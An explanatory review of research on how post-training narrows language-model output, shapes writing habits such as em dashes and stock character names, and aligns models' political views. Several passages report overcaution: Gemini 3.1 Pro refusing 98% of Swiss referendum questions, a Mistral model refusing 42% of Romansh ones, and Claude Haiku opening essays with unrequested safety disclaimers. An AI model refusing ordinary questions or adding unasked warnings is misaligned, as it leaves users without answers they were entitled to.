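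$$\frac{C_{\text{base}}-C_{\text{tuned}}}{A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{tuned}}}$$

The table applies this to the final model in the direct line.

| Test | All answers, base to tuned | Correct answers, base to tuned | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: following stated rules | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP: short programs | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
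| HumanEval: programming problems | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives lower figures, 83.4% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. For the reasoning line, the same formula gives about 95% and 65%. The researchers may have swapped the two shares for MBPP, since 38% is 100% minus 62%. Either way, nearly all the variety lost on IFEval was among acceptable answers, while nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval came from mistakes.

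IFEval is probably the best guide to open-ended requests, because it counts an answer as correct if it follows rules such as a required format, whatever else it says. The calculation is approximate, because it includes only prompts that a model answered correctly at least twice, and the averages for the base and tuned models may therefore cover different prompts.

*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) applies a similar idea to games by calculating the most variety a model could have at a given accuracy. For example, if a position has four equally good moves, a perfect player can still choose evenly among them. Standard supervised fine-tuning pushed models below this limit early in training, so greater accuracy explained only part of the loss of variety.

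Variety among correct answers has little value to someone who wants one solution to a math problem. On GSM8K, the base model was right 56% of the time, and taking the most common of its 16 answers raised this to about 80%. The final reasoning model was right 93% of the time, and the same method added only 0.4 points because its answers were so alike.

A language model acting as judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the average distance between stories fell from 0.54 for the base model to about 0.20 for the final models. A reader may get a better story from a final model, but it will be much more like the stories other readers get when they make the same request.

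### More varied words, more similar meanings

The reasoning line's stories became closer in embedding distance, but their wording became more varied. A score for the number of different word sequences, adjusted for length, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the models use varied language to express the same content.

That conclusion may be too strong. The score pools all 16 stories, so a base model that keeps repeating a phrase within one story will also score low. When the researchers changed the sampling settings to allow less likely words, the base model's score rose to 0.36 without further training. Some of the increase after post-training could therefore come from less repetition within each story. On school mathematics, wording became less varied after post-training, and the score fell from 0.45 to 0.32. Still, the stories show that counting different words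 can miss a large loss of variety in content.

### What reinforcement learning alone does and doesn't test

The versions that skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization kept 93% of the base model's variety. This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these versions had barely changed from the base model and so would be expected to keep most of its variety. On school mathematics, they were right 50% to 61% of the time, against 56% for the base model. The judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

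One version, trained longer on code, learned to solve about two-thirds of the HumanEval problems, most of which the base model failed. Its answers as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but its correct answers were less varied (0.071 against 0.123). A separate measure of program structure hardly changed. Reinforcement learning may have narrowed the range of correct solutions in this case, but the evidence is mixed.

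The rewards mostly checked mathematics, code or stated rules, so they can't show what happens when developers optimize a chatbot to please people. The preference step in the other two lines can't show this either, because the comparisons came from pairing a strong model with a weak one or from a model acting as judge. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues remains more relevant to the effect of human ratings, despite its age and its focus on summaries.

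### One-sided data with three methods

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, varied the training method while keeping the data one-sided. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group, and trained models to always choose the same side.

Supervised fine-tuning, optimization directly on preference comparisons, and reinforcement learning on a learned reward all moved models toward the favoured side. The effect grew with more training or a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. With supervised fine-tuning, models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. So narrow data can narrow a model under any of these methods, but the experiment doesn't show how the methods compare on varied data.

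The paper also found a loss more serious than a narrow default: the models became less able to give other answers when told to. At first they could take either side on instruction, but with more training they increasingly gave the favoured answer whatever the instructions. Usually they failed because they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view, and seldom because they refused. Training them further only to recognise the matching answer restored much of the ability and left the default mostly in place. A developer could therefore keep a consistent default without giving up the alternatives, at least in this artificial setting.

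### Other models and sampling settings

The Olmo results come from one model family at one size, sampled at a fairly low temperature. At temperature $T$, a program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly. At the study's setting of 0.6, a 70%–30% choice between two tokens becomes roughly 80%–20%.

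Karouzos and colleagues tested the base model at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and found that the lower setting had reduced its variety by about 11%, much less than the 62% loss in the reasoning line. But they didn't test the post-trained models this way, and they also changed how many unlikely tokens the program excluded. The check makes it unlikely that temperature caused the main result, but the exact percentages could differ in normal use.

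The narrowing also occurs in models other than Olmo 3. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested the four stages of the earlier OLMo 2 by measuring how hard each new answer is for a language model to predict from the previous ones. Variety fell at every step, including reinforcement learning, on two sets of prompts. But in the Olmo 3 reasoning line, the last step restored a little variety, so that step's effect apparently depends on what came before it.

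*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with up to 72 billion parameters. Post-training substantially reduced the variety of features such as a story's location, and larger post-trained models generally produced less variety than smaller ones. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of each training step, but it makes small model size an unlikely explanation for the losses of variety in Olmo 3.

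When each model repeats itself more, the similarity between models also rises, even if their typical answers don't move closer in direction. In Olmo 3, within-model repetition rose by about 30%, from about 0.68 to between 0.88 and 0.89. If two developers' models both changed this much, that alone would raise the similarity between them by about 30%.

The available comparisons of two models don't separate that effect from real convergence. Fortier and colleagues found that answers from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were already strikingly similar after supervised fine-tuning, and Qiu and colleagues found that preference optimization then brought the two models much closer. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore produce much of the similarity, but it doesn't produce all of it.

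## Are newer models' words and grammar further from human writing?

Post-training narrows the range of what a model writes, but this doesn't show whether its writing has moved further from people's, because a model can repeat itself more without doing so. Counting words and punctuation marks in human and chatbot text is a good way to compare the two. Current chatbots still differ clearly from people on many of these counts, but some of their best-known habits seem to have faded, and others have appeared.

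Tracking these habits over time can test the view that repeated optimization pulls models away from human writing. If each generation builds on the last one's habits, as in the calculation of repeated rounds, the same words should become more common with every release. If developers suppress the habits users complain about, those should fade while new ones appear. If starting from a new base model removes the habits, their rates should fall back towards human ones even when developers don't target them.

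### "Delve" and the long dash

Complaints about chatbot prose began with words such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm", which suddenly became more common in scientific papers after ChatGPT appeared. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) looked for similar habits in 18 recent models from 11 developers. They gave each model 112 everyday writing tasks, such as declining a discount by email, up to ten times each. They compared the results with blog posts, tweets, emails from the energy company Enron and chat messages from software projects, all written before ChatGPT.

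In all four kinds of writing, the median model used "delve", "tapestry" and "hope this email finds you" no more often than people did. These habits have probably faded, but the test can't prove it, because the researchers didn't run older models for comparison and didn't include scientific writing, where "delve" first drew attention. A few models may also still overuse a word without raising the median.

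The em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, was the only feature the models used far more often than people did in all four kinds of writing. The models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while none of the human collections exceeded 0.041. Keyboards may explain part of the gap. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out that most have no em dash key, so few people would bother to type one in a quick email or tweet.

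Professional writers use em dashes much more. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, found an average of 3.2 per 1,000 words in eight published essays, with a range from 0.3 to 17.1. Freeburg then had 12 models write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics.

| Developer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.1 (GPT-4o), 4.2 (GPT-4o Mini), 10.6 (GPT-4.1), 1.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Anthropic | 7.5 (Claude Haiku 3.5), 8.3 (Sonnet 4), 9.1 (Opus 4.6) |
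| DeepSeek | 7.0 (V3) |
| Google | 3.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 1.3 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Meta | 0 (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) |

All the models except Meta's used dashes at rates within the range of the human essays. Meta's Llama models used none, while Claude models used more than the average essayist. The same chatbot can therefore look extreme compared with Enron's emails but ordinary compared with a literary essay.

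The rate of em dashes in OpenAI's models more than doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell by about 87% in GPT-5.4. Freeburg infers that the company found the habit and reduced it. To show that developers adjust punctuation, Freeburg cites OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who acknowledged that the company had changed the frequency of em dashes to suit users. But Freeburg dates that statement to 2024, before GPT-4.1 came out, so the change Altman described can't explain the later drop. Anthropic's rates rise slightly from older to newer models, but the three models differ in size, and each rate comes from only ten essays.

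Freeburg traces the em dash habit to markdown, a simple code for formatting web text that uses hyphens to mark lists and dividing lines. Freeburg's theory is that base models learn from markdown to use dashes as boundaries, and post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency. There is little direct evidence for this. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the post-trained version wrote none in 9,241. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to test because it fits both high and low rates. The comparison between companies is more informative. Whatever the base models learned, post-training evidently didn't change em dash use in the same direction for all of them.

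### Elias and the lighthouse

Models from several developers share some habits in fiction that are very rare in human writing. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked small models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute to write a story on no set subject. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% included a lighthouse, and 88% included at least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker". The table shows uses per million words.

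| Word | Chatbot stories | Published novels | Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Human preferences don't explain the models' use of the name Elias, though they may explain why models compare time to a river. Amateur writers on Reddit used the 11 words about as rarely as novelists did. On this task, the models write similarly to each other and very differently from people.

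The models don't simply reproduce the stories in their training data either. Fewer than 4% of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contain any of the 11 words. The share is 3% in the supervised fine-tuning examples, 8% in the preferred answers for preference optimization, and 11% in the reinforcement learning data. Copyrighted characters and sexual content are common in the other stories. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from both and so leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice, but they haven't tested this. Other companies' models wrote many of Olmo 3's example answers, so the words may also have come from those models.

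Stock phrases can stand out just as much. *Antislop* (2025) reports that one of Mistral's models used variants of "eyes never leaving" 102 times and of "voice barely a whisper" 62 times in its answers to 96 writing prompts.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested an obvious remedy for overused words, which is to ban them. It told each of 20 models to avoid its own 20 most frequent character names. The chance that two characters drawn from a model's stories had the same name fell from about 7.3% to 1.6%, but most of the remaining repetition came from names the model had started to overuse instead, such as "Hemlock" for one of Google's Gemma models. The paper says the new names were as heavily concentrated as the old ones, but its own figures contradict this, since repetition fell by more than three-quarters.

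The ban made the models less repetitive, but the replacement names were less like real ones. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in official US records fell from 52% to 20%. In German stories, the share whose first name appears in a Berlin birth register fell from 43% to 9%. A version of Gemma that other researchers had retrained to avoid overused words also began to overuse others, so the problem isn't limited to instructions in a prompt.

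### Where words like "nuanced" come from

To find out when models start to overuse certain words, Juzek and Ward compared the base and post-trained versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. They had both versions continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 51.4 times. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million.

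The percentage for "nuanced" is so large because the base model hardly ever used the word. Its rate of 0.6 per million amounts to one or two uses in 2.3 million words, so one more or one fewer would change the percentage greatly. The increase is still real, since the post-trained model used the word more than 100 times in 2.2 million words.

Juzek and Ward also had a good human baseline, the second halves of the same abstracts. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also significantly more common in its output than in the human text. Some words are on the list by accident, such as "radar", which rose because a few abstracts were about radar and the post-trained model stayed on the subject.

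The comparison can't show which training step was responsible, because Meta used both supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and preference optimization on the post-trained version. Juzek and Ward consider preference optimization the more likely cause because no earlier work had linked supervised fine-tuning to overused words. But a model that learns to imitate answers will also learn their vocabulary, so the lack of earlier evidence isn't a strong reason to rule out supervised fine-tuning.

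Juzek and Ward therefore tested directly whether raters like these words. The post-trained Llama model wrote hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. They chose 30 pairs of versions of similar length, one with many of the words that post-training had made more common and one with few. They recruited 400 people to judge 20 pairs each. Technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so 90% of the recruits were in Africa.

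Juzek and Ward excluded 187 participants, nearly half of the total: 158 for failing attention checks, 18 for answering too fast and 11 for completing too few items. This left 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. Excluding random clicks makes a real preference easier to detect, but it also makes the experiment less like commercial rating work, where some careless choices presumably end up in the training data and dilute any preference.

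The remaining participants chose the word-rich version 52.4% of the time. By the main test, chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time, but that test treats every rating as independent, even though the same people rated many of the 30 pairs. A second analysis allowed for this and gave the same average, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Its published significance test compares the average with zero instead of 50%, the rate expected if participants had no preference. The average is only 1.5 standard errors from 50%, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The growth calculated over repeated rounds starts from this preference, which may be smaller than 52.4% or absent.

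Participants chose the word-rich version 54.5% of the time when it didn't contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% when it did. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards, so it needs a separate test. They suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. The calculation of repeated rounds doesn't account for such a reaction. The experiment didn't test "delve", because the researchers removed every text that contained it or any of 20 other notorious words.

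### Longer sentences and less varied grammar

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared two generations of models on a task that journalists had also done. They gave each model the headline of a New York Times article and the first three words of its opening paragraph, and had it write the rest. The older group was six LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023. The newer group, tested in 2025, included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, a newer Mistral model and three Qwen 2.5 models. The researchers analyzed each sentence with a computer grammar of English that linguists have developed over decades.

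The grammar assigns every phrase to a type of construction, such as a noun with an adjective before it. Gude and colleagues measured the variety of these types with the Shannon index. This index is the logarithm of the diversity measure that Wright and colleagues used for factual claims. Journalists used the most varied constructions, followed by the 2023 models and then the newer models. The journalists' score hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so a change in news writing can't explain the difference between the models.

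Simpler measurements also show how the models changed. A token here is a word or a punctuation mark.

| Measure | Journalists, 2023 and 2025 | 2023 models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length in tokens | 22.3 and 22.2 | 18.2–19.4 | 25.6–29.9 |
| Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | 33% and 32% | 35–39% | 1–4% |
| Sentences the grammar could analyze | 93% and 95% | 96–98% | 98–99% |

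The older models wrote somewhat shorter sentences than journalists, and the newer ones wrote longer sentences. The share of short sentences shows more clearly that the newer models are further from human writing, since it fell from slightly above the human level to almost zero. Yet the newer models' long sentences were easier for the program to analyze, which suggests that they are long in a regular, predictable way.

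The difference between models and journalists also reversed for word types. The grammar sorts words by how they behave in a sentence, so a verb that takes an object belongs to a different type from one that introduces a reported statement. The 2023 models used a greater variety of these types than journalists did, while the newer models used a smaller variety than journalists. The fall in variety between generations therefore brought the models towards the human level before taking them past it.

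The difference between the groups may have little to do with release date. The 2023 models were base models and the newer ones had gone through post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of release date from that of post-training. Even the two Mistral models, which are the same size, differ in post-training. The prompts also differed. The base models continued the text, while the researchers told the newer models to act as professional journalists and write a paragraph of, for example, two or three sentences. A limit on the number of sentences could encourage longer ones.

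Some of the older models' human-like variety probably came from making up details. The prompt was a headline and three words, which don't show whom a reporter interviewed, but the base models often supplied names and quotations anyway. The newer models tended to leave out names, dates and measurements, and Gude and colleagues suggest that the models did this to avoid factual errors. On this task, greater care about facts can make a model's grammar less like a journalist's.

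### A richer vocabulary than people use

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produces texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, found a different change in OpenAI's models. They collected one essay from each of 240 people on whether broad knowledge is better than specialized knowledge, a question from an English examination. They divided the people into eight groups of 30 by education and by whether English was their first language. Four OpenAI models each wrote 30 essays on the same question. The table shows the average number of different words in every run of 50 words, how much that number varied between essays (its standard deviation), and the average essay length.

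| Writer | Different words per 50 | Variation between essays | Essay length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, by group | 38.3–38.7 | 1.6–2.1 | 266–287 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.3 | 0.6 | 468 |
| GPT-4 | 41.5 | 0.6 | 543 |
| GPT-4.5 | 44.2 | 0.8 | 350 |
| o4-mini | 45.0 | 0.6 | 501 |

The vocabulary gap between people and the model doubled from about 2.8 words per 50 with GPT-3.5 to 5.7 with GPT-4.5. The newer model was further from human writing because its vocabulary was more varied. In length, though, GPT-4.5 was the closest of the four models to the human essays.

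Vocabulary also varied two to four times as much between people's essays as between any one model's. But the variation between a model's essays didn't shrink as models' writing moved further from human writing, and it was slightly larger for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5.

The result comes from one question and one developer's models. The researchers paid writers a fixed fee, so some may have written quickly and repeated words they could have varied. Still, people with doctorates did not use a richer vocabulary than people who had only finished high school, so a better-educated comparison group would not have removed the difference.

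Roongta and colleagues also found that all 18 models they tested, from many developers, scored higher than the human texts on a standard measure of vocabulary variety, in every kind of writing. In email, where the human and model texts were most similar in length, people scored 101.5 and the models scored from 107.3 to 149.8. The human emails weren't replies to the same requests, so the size of the gap is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, which is newer than any model Kendro and colleagues tested, had the lowest score of the models. But it is a small model, and the two studies used different measures, so its score is only a hint that the vocabulary of OpenAI's models has stopped moving away from people's.

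A model can also have an average variety of vocabulary and still repeat itself. Mistral Large ranked near the middle of the 18 models in vocabulary variety, but on a typical task, about 92% of its answers began with the same five words.

These findings and the less varied grammar in news paragraphs can both be true. A writer who replaces "said" with "noted", "observed" and "remarked" uses a wider vocabulary but the same sentence pattern. The studies also compare models with different kinds of human writers. Gude and colleagues used professional journalists, who may vary their grammar more than paid volunteers writing an exam essay. A study would need to measure vocabulary and grammar in the same models, against the same group of writers, to show how much the two trends differ.

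### A change of style across developers

*Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) compares older and newer models' responses to the same prompts. Other researchers had given the prompts to six models in 2024, asking for essays on climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation. In 2026, six newer models answered them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. All the models in both groups had gone through post-training, possibly with small differences in method, so the study doesn't compare base models with assistants.

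For the essays on health misinformation, Rudnicka and Juzek recorded how often each model used the 150 most frequent words, then found the combination of word frequencies that varied most across the texts. The calculation didn't use release dates, yet it put all six models from the first group on one side and five of the six from the second group on the other. The exception, Mistral Nemo, came out in mid-2024, so its position also fits a split by release date. When they ran an older Mistral model again, its new essays landed close to its original ones, so the split is unlikely to have come from how they collected the texts.

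Formal words such as "individuals", "significant" and "promoting" were common in the 2024 essays. The 2026 essays used "because", "truth", "real", "not" and "but" more often, which Rudnicka and Juzek read as a more direct and argumentative style. The earlier style was most extreme in GPT-3.5, the oldest OpenAI model, and the later style in GPT-5.4 Mini.

Many readers now complain about sentences of the form "not X but Y". The rise of "not" and "but" doesn't show how often models use that construction, since both words have many other uses. *Not X, but When* (2026), which examines the same habit in Mandarin, points out that earlier research on chatbots' favourite expressions measures only their frequency. A high count may mean either that models overuse the construction or that the subject calls for it. An essay on misinformation, for example, has good reason to contrast false claims with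 true ones.

Newer models used more contractions, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. On average, the 2026 models used negative contractions such as "don't" and "isn't" about 32 times as often as the 2024 models. Most of that increase came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and without it the increase was about ninefold. Counting all contractions, Claude Haiku went from 2,550 per million words in the older version to 30,612 in the newer one. OpenAI's models went from 120 for GPT-3.5 to 1,085 for GPT-4o and 1,236 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

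Some habits changed in opposite directions between companies. Claude models became more likely to open with a safety disclaimer, with the rate reaching 46% in Claude Haiku 4.5, while the rate in OpenAI's models dropped sharply, to 0.2% in GPT-5.4 Mini. Models from different developers thus seem to share a broad change in style while keeping or developing their own habits, which fits the growing differences in vocabulary that Qiu and colleagues found.

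Rudnicka and Juzek suggest that developers who buy text from the same suppliers might change style together, but they didn't test this. Shared tastes among raters or copying between models could have the same effect. They had no human essays written for the same prompts, so they can't show whether the newer style is closer to human writing. More contractions make writing sound less formal, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 30,612 per million words might match the human rate for such essays or far exceed it.

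### Accumulation, replacement or reset

The best-documented case of a habit growing over several releases is OpenAI's models mentioning goblins, though the growth wasn't continuous. GPT-5.4 mentioned them less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool telling the model to avoid goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI's search of the training data also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

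Changes in human writing complicate any such history. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* reports that em dashes have become more common in medical papers posted to medRxiv before peer review. Juzek and Ward note that nearly all the words that chatbots overuse were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. If people adopt chatbots' habits, or let chatbots write for them, the measured distance will shrink even if the models don't change. For example, if people use one em dash per 1,000 words and a chatbot uses nine, the chatbot's rate is nine times the human rate. If the chatbot writes a fifth of the text that researchers collect as human, the apparent human rate rises to 2.6, and the chatbot's rate is only about three and a half times as high. Comparisons with text from before ChatGPT avoid this problem, but they also count ordinary changes in the language as distance.

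The changes in individual habits look most like old habits being replaced by new ones. OpenAI's models used more em dashes and then fewer, "delve" no longer stands out in everyday writing, and the formal style of 2024 gave way to a more direct one. If preference optimization had simply kept strengthening the same tastes, newer essays should have become more formal. The models haven't returned to human rates in general either, since their vocabulary is still more varied than people's and their stories are still full of stock names.

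Newer models may still be moving slowly away from human writing in features that users rarely complain about, because developers have less reason to correct them. The best candidate is the growing vocabulary of OpenAI's models up to 2025, though four models from one company are too few to establish a trend. Another is the near disappearance of short sentences from models' news paragraphs, but that may have happened all at once, when developers turned base models into assistants.

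## Do models from different developers hold the same political and moral views?

Models from nearly all developers give answers somewhat left of centre on abstract questionnaires. They differ much more on concrete decisions and on subjects that are sensitive in a developer's home country. Two chatbots can write in very different styles and still take the same side in a political argument. A model's "view" here means the position it gives by default, when nobody has asked it to play a part or argue a case. This position is not evidence of a belief, and it can change with the format or language of the question.

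Two models can have the same political lean and still disagree on many questions. Suppose each gives the left-wing answer to 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If they do so on the same questions, they always agree. If their answers are independent of each other, they agree on only about 58% of the questions ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). Their average position on a left-right scale is the same in both cases, so a comparison of models also has to look at individual answers.

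### Sixty-six models on a Swiss questionnaire

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, to 66 models from 27 families and five countries. The models answered in German, choosing between yes, rather yes, rather no and no. The study compared their answers with those that 184 members of the lower house of parliament had given to the same questions for the 2023 election.

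Barmettler used 67 of the questions to map the politicians by the directions in which their answers varied most, then placed the models on the same map. All 66 models fell in one small area to the left of the parliamentary average. They usually agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Neither the developer's country, nor the release date, nor open weights predicted a model's position. In 12 pairs of older and newer models, six moved one way and six the other.

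The models also agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did. Barmettler scored the answers as 100, 75, 25 and 0, and measured the agreement between two respondents with answers $a_i$ and $b_i$ to $n$ questions as

$$100\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-b_i)^2}{100^2}\right)$$

The average was 92.3% for 19 leading models, one from each of 19 families, and 88.6% for members of one party.

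This measure strongly favors cautious answers. Two respondents who choose at random between "rather yes" and "rather no" disagree half the time but score 87.5% on average, because each disagreement loses only a quarter of a point. They would average 50% if they chose between "yes" and "no" instead. If models choose the middle answers more often than politicians do, they could score higher than a party without agreeing on more issues. Barmettler also replaced unusable answers with 50, so two unusable answers to the same question count as perfect agreement.

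The leftward lean is better supported than the comparison with parties. A respondent who always chose middle answers would be about equally far from parties on the left and right, whereas the models were clearly closer to those on the left. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found the same uniformity on the Political Compass, a test that scores people on an economic and a social scale. It suggests shared training data as the reason but didn't test this.

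### The same models on real referenda

Barmettler then had nine leading models vote on 48 Swiss referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version, each model received the German summary from the government's official booklet and had to answer yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight models.

The left-wing lean disappeared on these referenda. On the questionnaire, the eight models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre, a centrist party, but on the referenda they agreed with The Centre 22 points more. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which parties it agreed with on the referenda, though eight models are too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

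The models also disagreed much more with one another. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on 97.9% of the 48 referenda, and xAI's Grok 4.20 matched it on 60.4%. GPT-5.4 was on the losing side once and Grok 19 times, so the two must have voted the same way on only 28 or 30 referenda.

Grok voted yes three times and Mistral's model eight times. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which Barmettler interprets as an aversion to change. Left-wing parties favour change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will seem to agree with the centre. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral's model but not the other six models, which approved 45% to 65% of the proposals.

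Memory is another possible reason, because the models' training text probably included news reports of many results. Barmettler argues that even perfect recall couldn't explain the shift towards the centre, but it could if centrist parties were on the winning side more often than left-wing ones. A model that repeated every result would agree with each party as often as the voters did. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but that test was small. Cohere's Command A, for example, matched 80% of the earlier results and six of the eight later ones.

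The language of the ballot affected some models far more than others. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the referenda, while Mistral's model did so on 50%. Mistral's share of yes votes rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, although the model refused 42% of the Romansh questions. These differences didn't match the real voting gap between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons.

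### Studies that find larger differences

Models look less alike in role-play than on the questionnaire. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over a minimum wage, in which the pressure to take a side increased over four stages. Three language models scored the answers on ten traits, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority. Two of these judges, Grok and Claude, were also among the eight models tested. On an overall scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), Khetan and Khetan report that seven models scored between 19 and 39 and only Grok scored on the right.

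Their figures are inconsistent. The text puts Grok at −22.7, and the two sets of results below give two other values.

| Model | Overall score in the summary by model | Overall score in the breakdown by trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.64 | 22.33 |
| DeepSeek | 37.32 | 21.56 |
| GPT | 29.11 | 24.47 |
| Gemini | 28.43 | 14.18 |
| Qwen, newer release | 26.10 | 25.24 |
| Qwen, older release | 25.71 | 20.03 |
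| Claude | 24.79 | 27.59 |
| Grok | −7.81 | −17.84 |

Grok is last in both columns, so it probably does differ from the other seven models, although its score of −7.81 was not reliably different from zero. The order of those seven means little, since Claude is seventh in one column and first in the other. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, it scored 15.5 rather than zero, so some of the seven may be only slightly left of what the judges score as balanced.

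Models with similar totals can also disagree on particular issues. All eight models supported letting a speaker with extreme views give a talk, but GPT supported raising the minimum wage to $25, Claude and Grok opposed it, and DeepSeek supported it conditionally.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages instead of asking the models for opinions. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and judged how favourable the writer was to the person. Asking for descriptions is closer to how people use chatbots, but the results depend on how a model judges tone as well as on what it writes.

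American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. Among American models, Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive values, and Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini, so Grok was not the outlier in this test, although it later was in *PoliticsBench*.

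These results are compatible with the Swiss ones. To compare regions, Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average score for each ideological category, which removes whatever all the models share, while Barmettler measured the shared part. The studies also covered different subjects. A Chinese developer has strong reasons to control what its chatbot writes about Hong Kong, but few to care about a Swiss minimum wage. Language also accounts for some of the gap, since the comparison of American and Chinese models changed both the language and the developer.

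Studies disagree about how much a model's political answers depend on the language of the questions. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave seven open models the Political Compass test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions. Every model's position differed significantly between languages. Larger models were generally further towards the libertarian left, but answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian didn't always follow that pattern. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found few differences between English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They had first excluded nine of their 15 models because those models' answers changed too much with the wording. Both the choice of languages and the exclusion of unstable models could explain why they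 found less variation.

### Do values converge as models become more capable?

The best-known claim that they do comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. From choices among 500 outcomes, they estimated how much each model values each outcome. If outcome $x$ has an average value $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, the model prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

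$$\Pr(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ again turns a number into a probability. Each model then has a list of 500 values, and the researchers compared the lists using the cosine. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had more similar values. On 150 American policy proposals, most models also clustered together on the left of a map of politicians, although another language model had supplied the politicians' positions.

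Much of this convergence could arise because more capable models' values can be measured more reliably. Mazeika and colleagues also found that weaker models are less consistent, and more often prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Inconsistent answers add noise to the estimated values, which lowers the measured correlation between models. Suppose a share $R$ of the variation in each model's estimated values is stable and the rest is noise. Two models whose stable values have a correlation of 0.8 will then have a measured correlation of about $0.8R$, which is 0.40 when $R$ is 0.5 and 0.72 when $R$ is 0.9. More capable models would therefore appear to converge even if their underlying values were no closer. Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that overlapping pretraining data causes the convergence.

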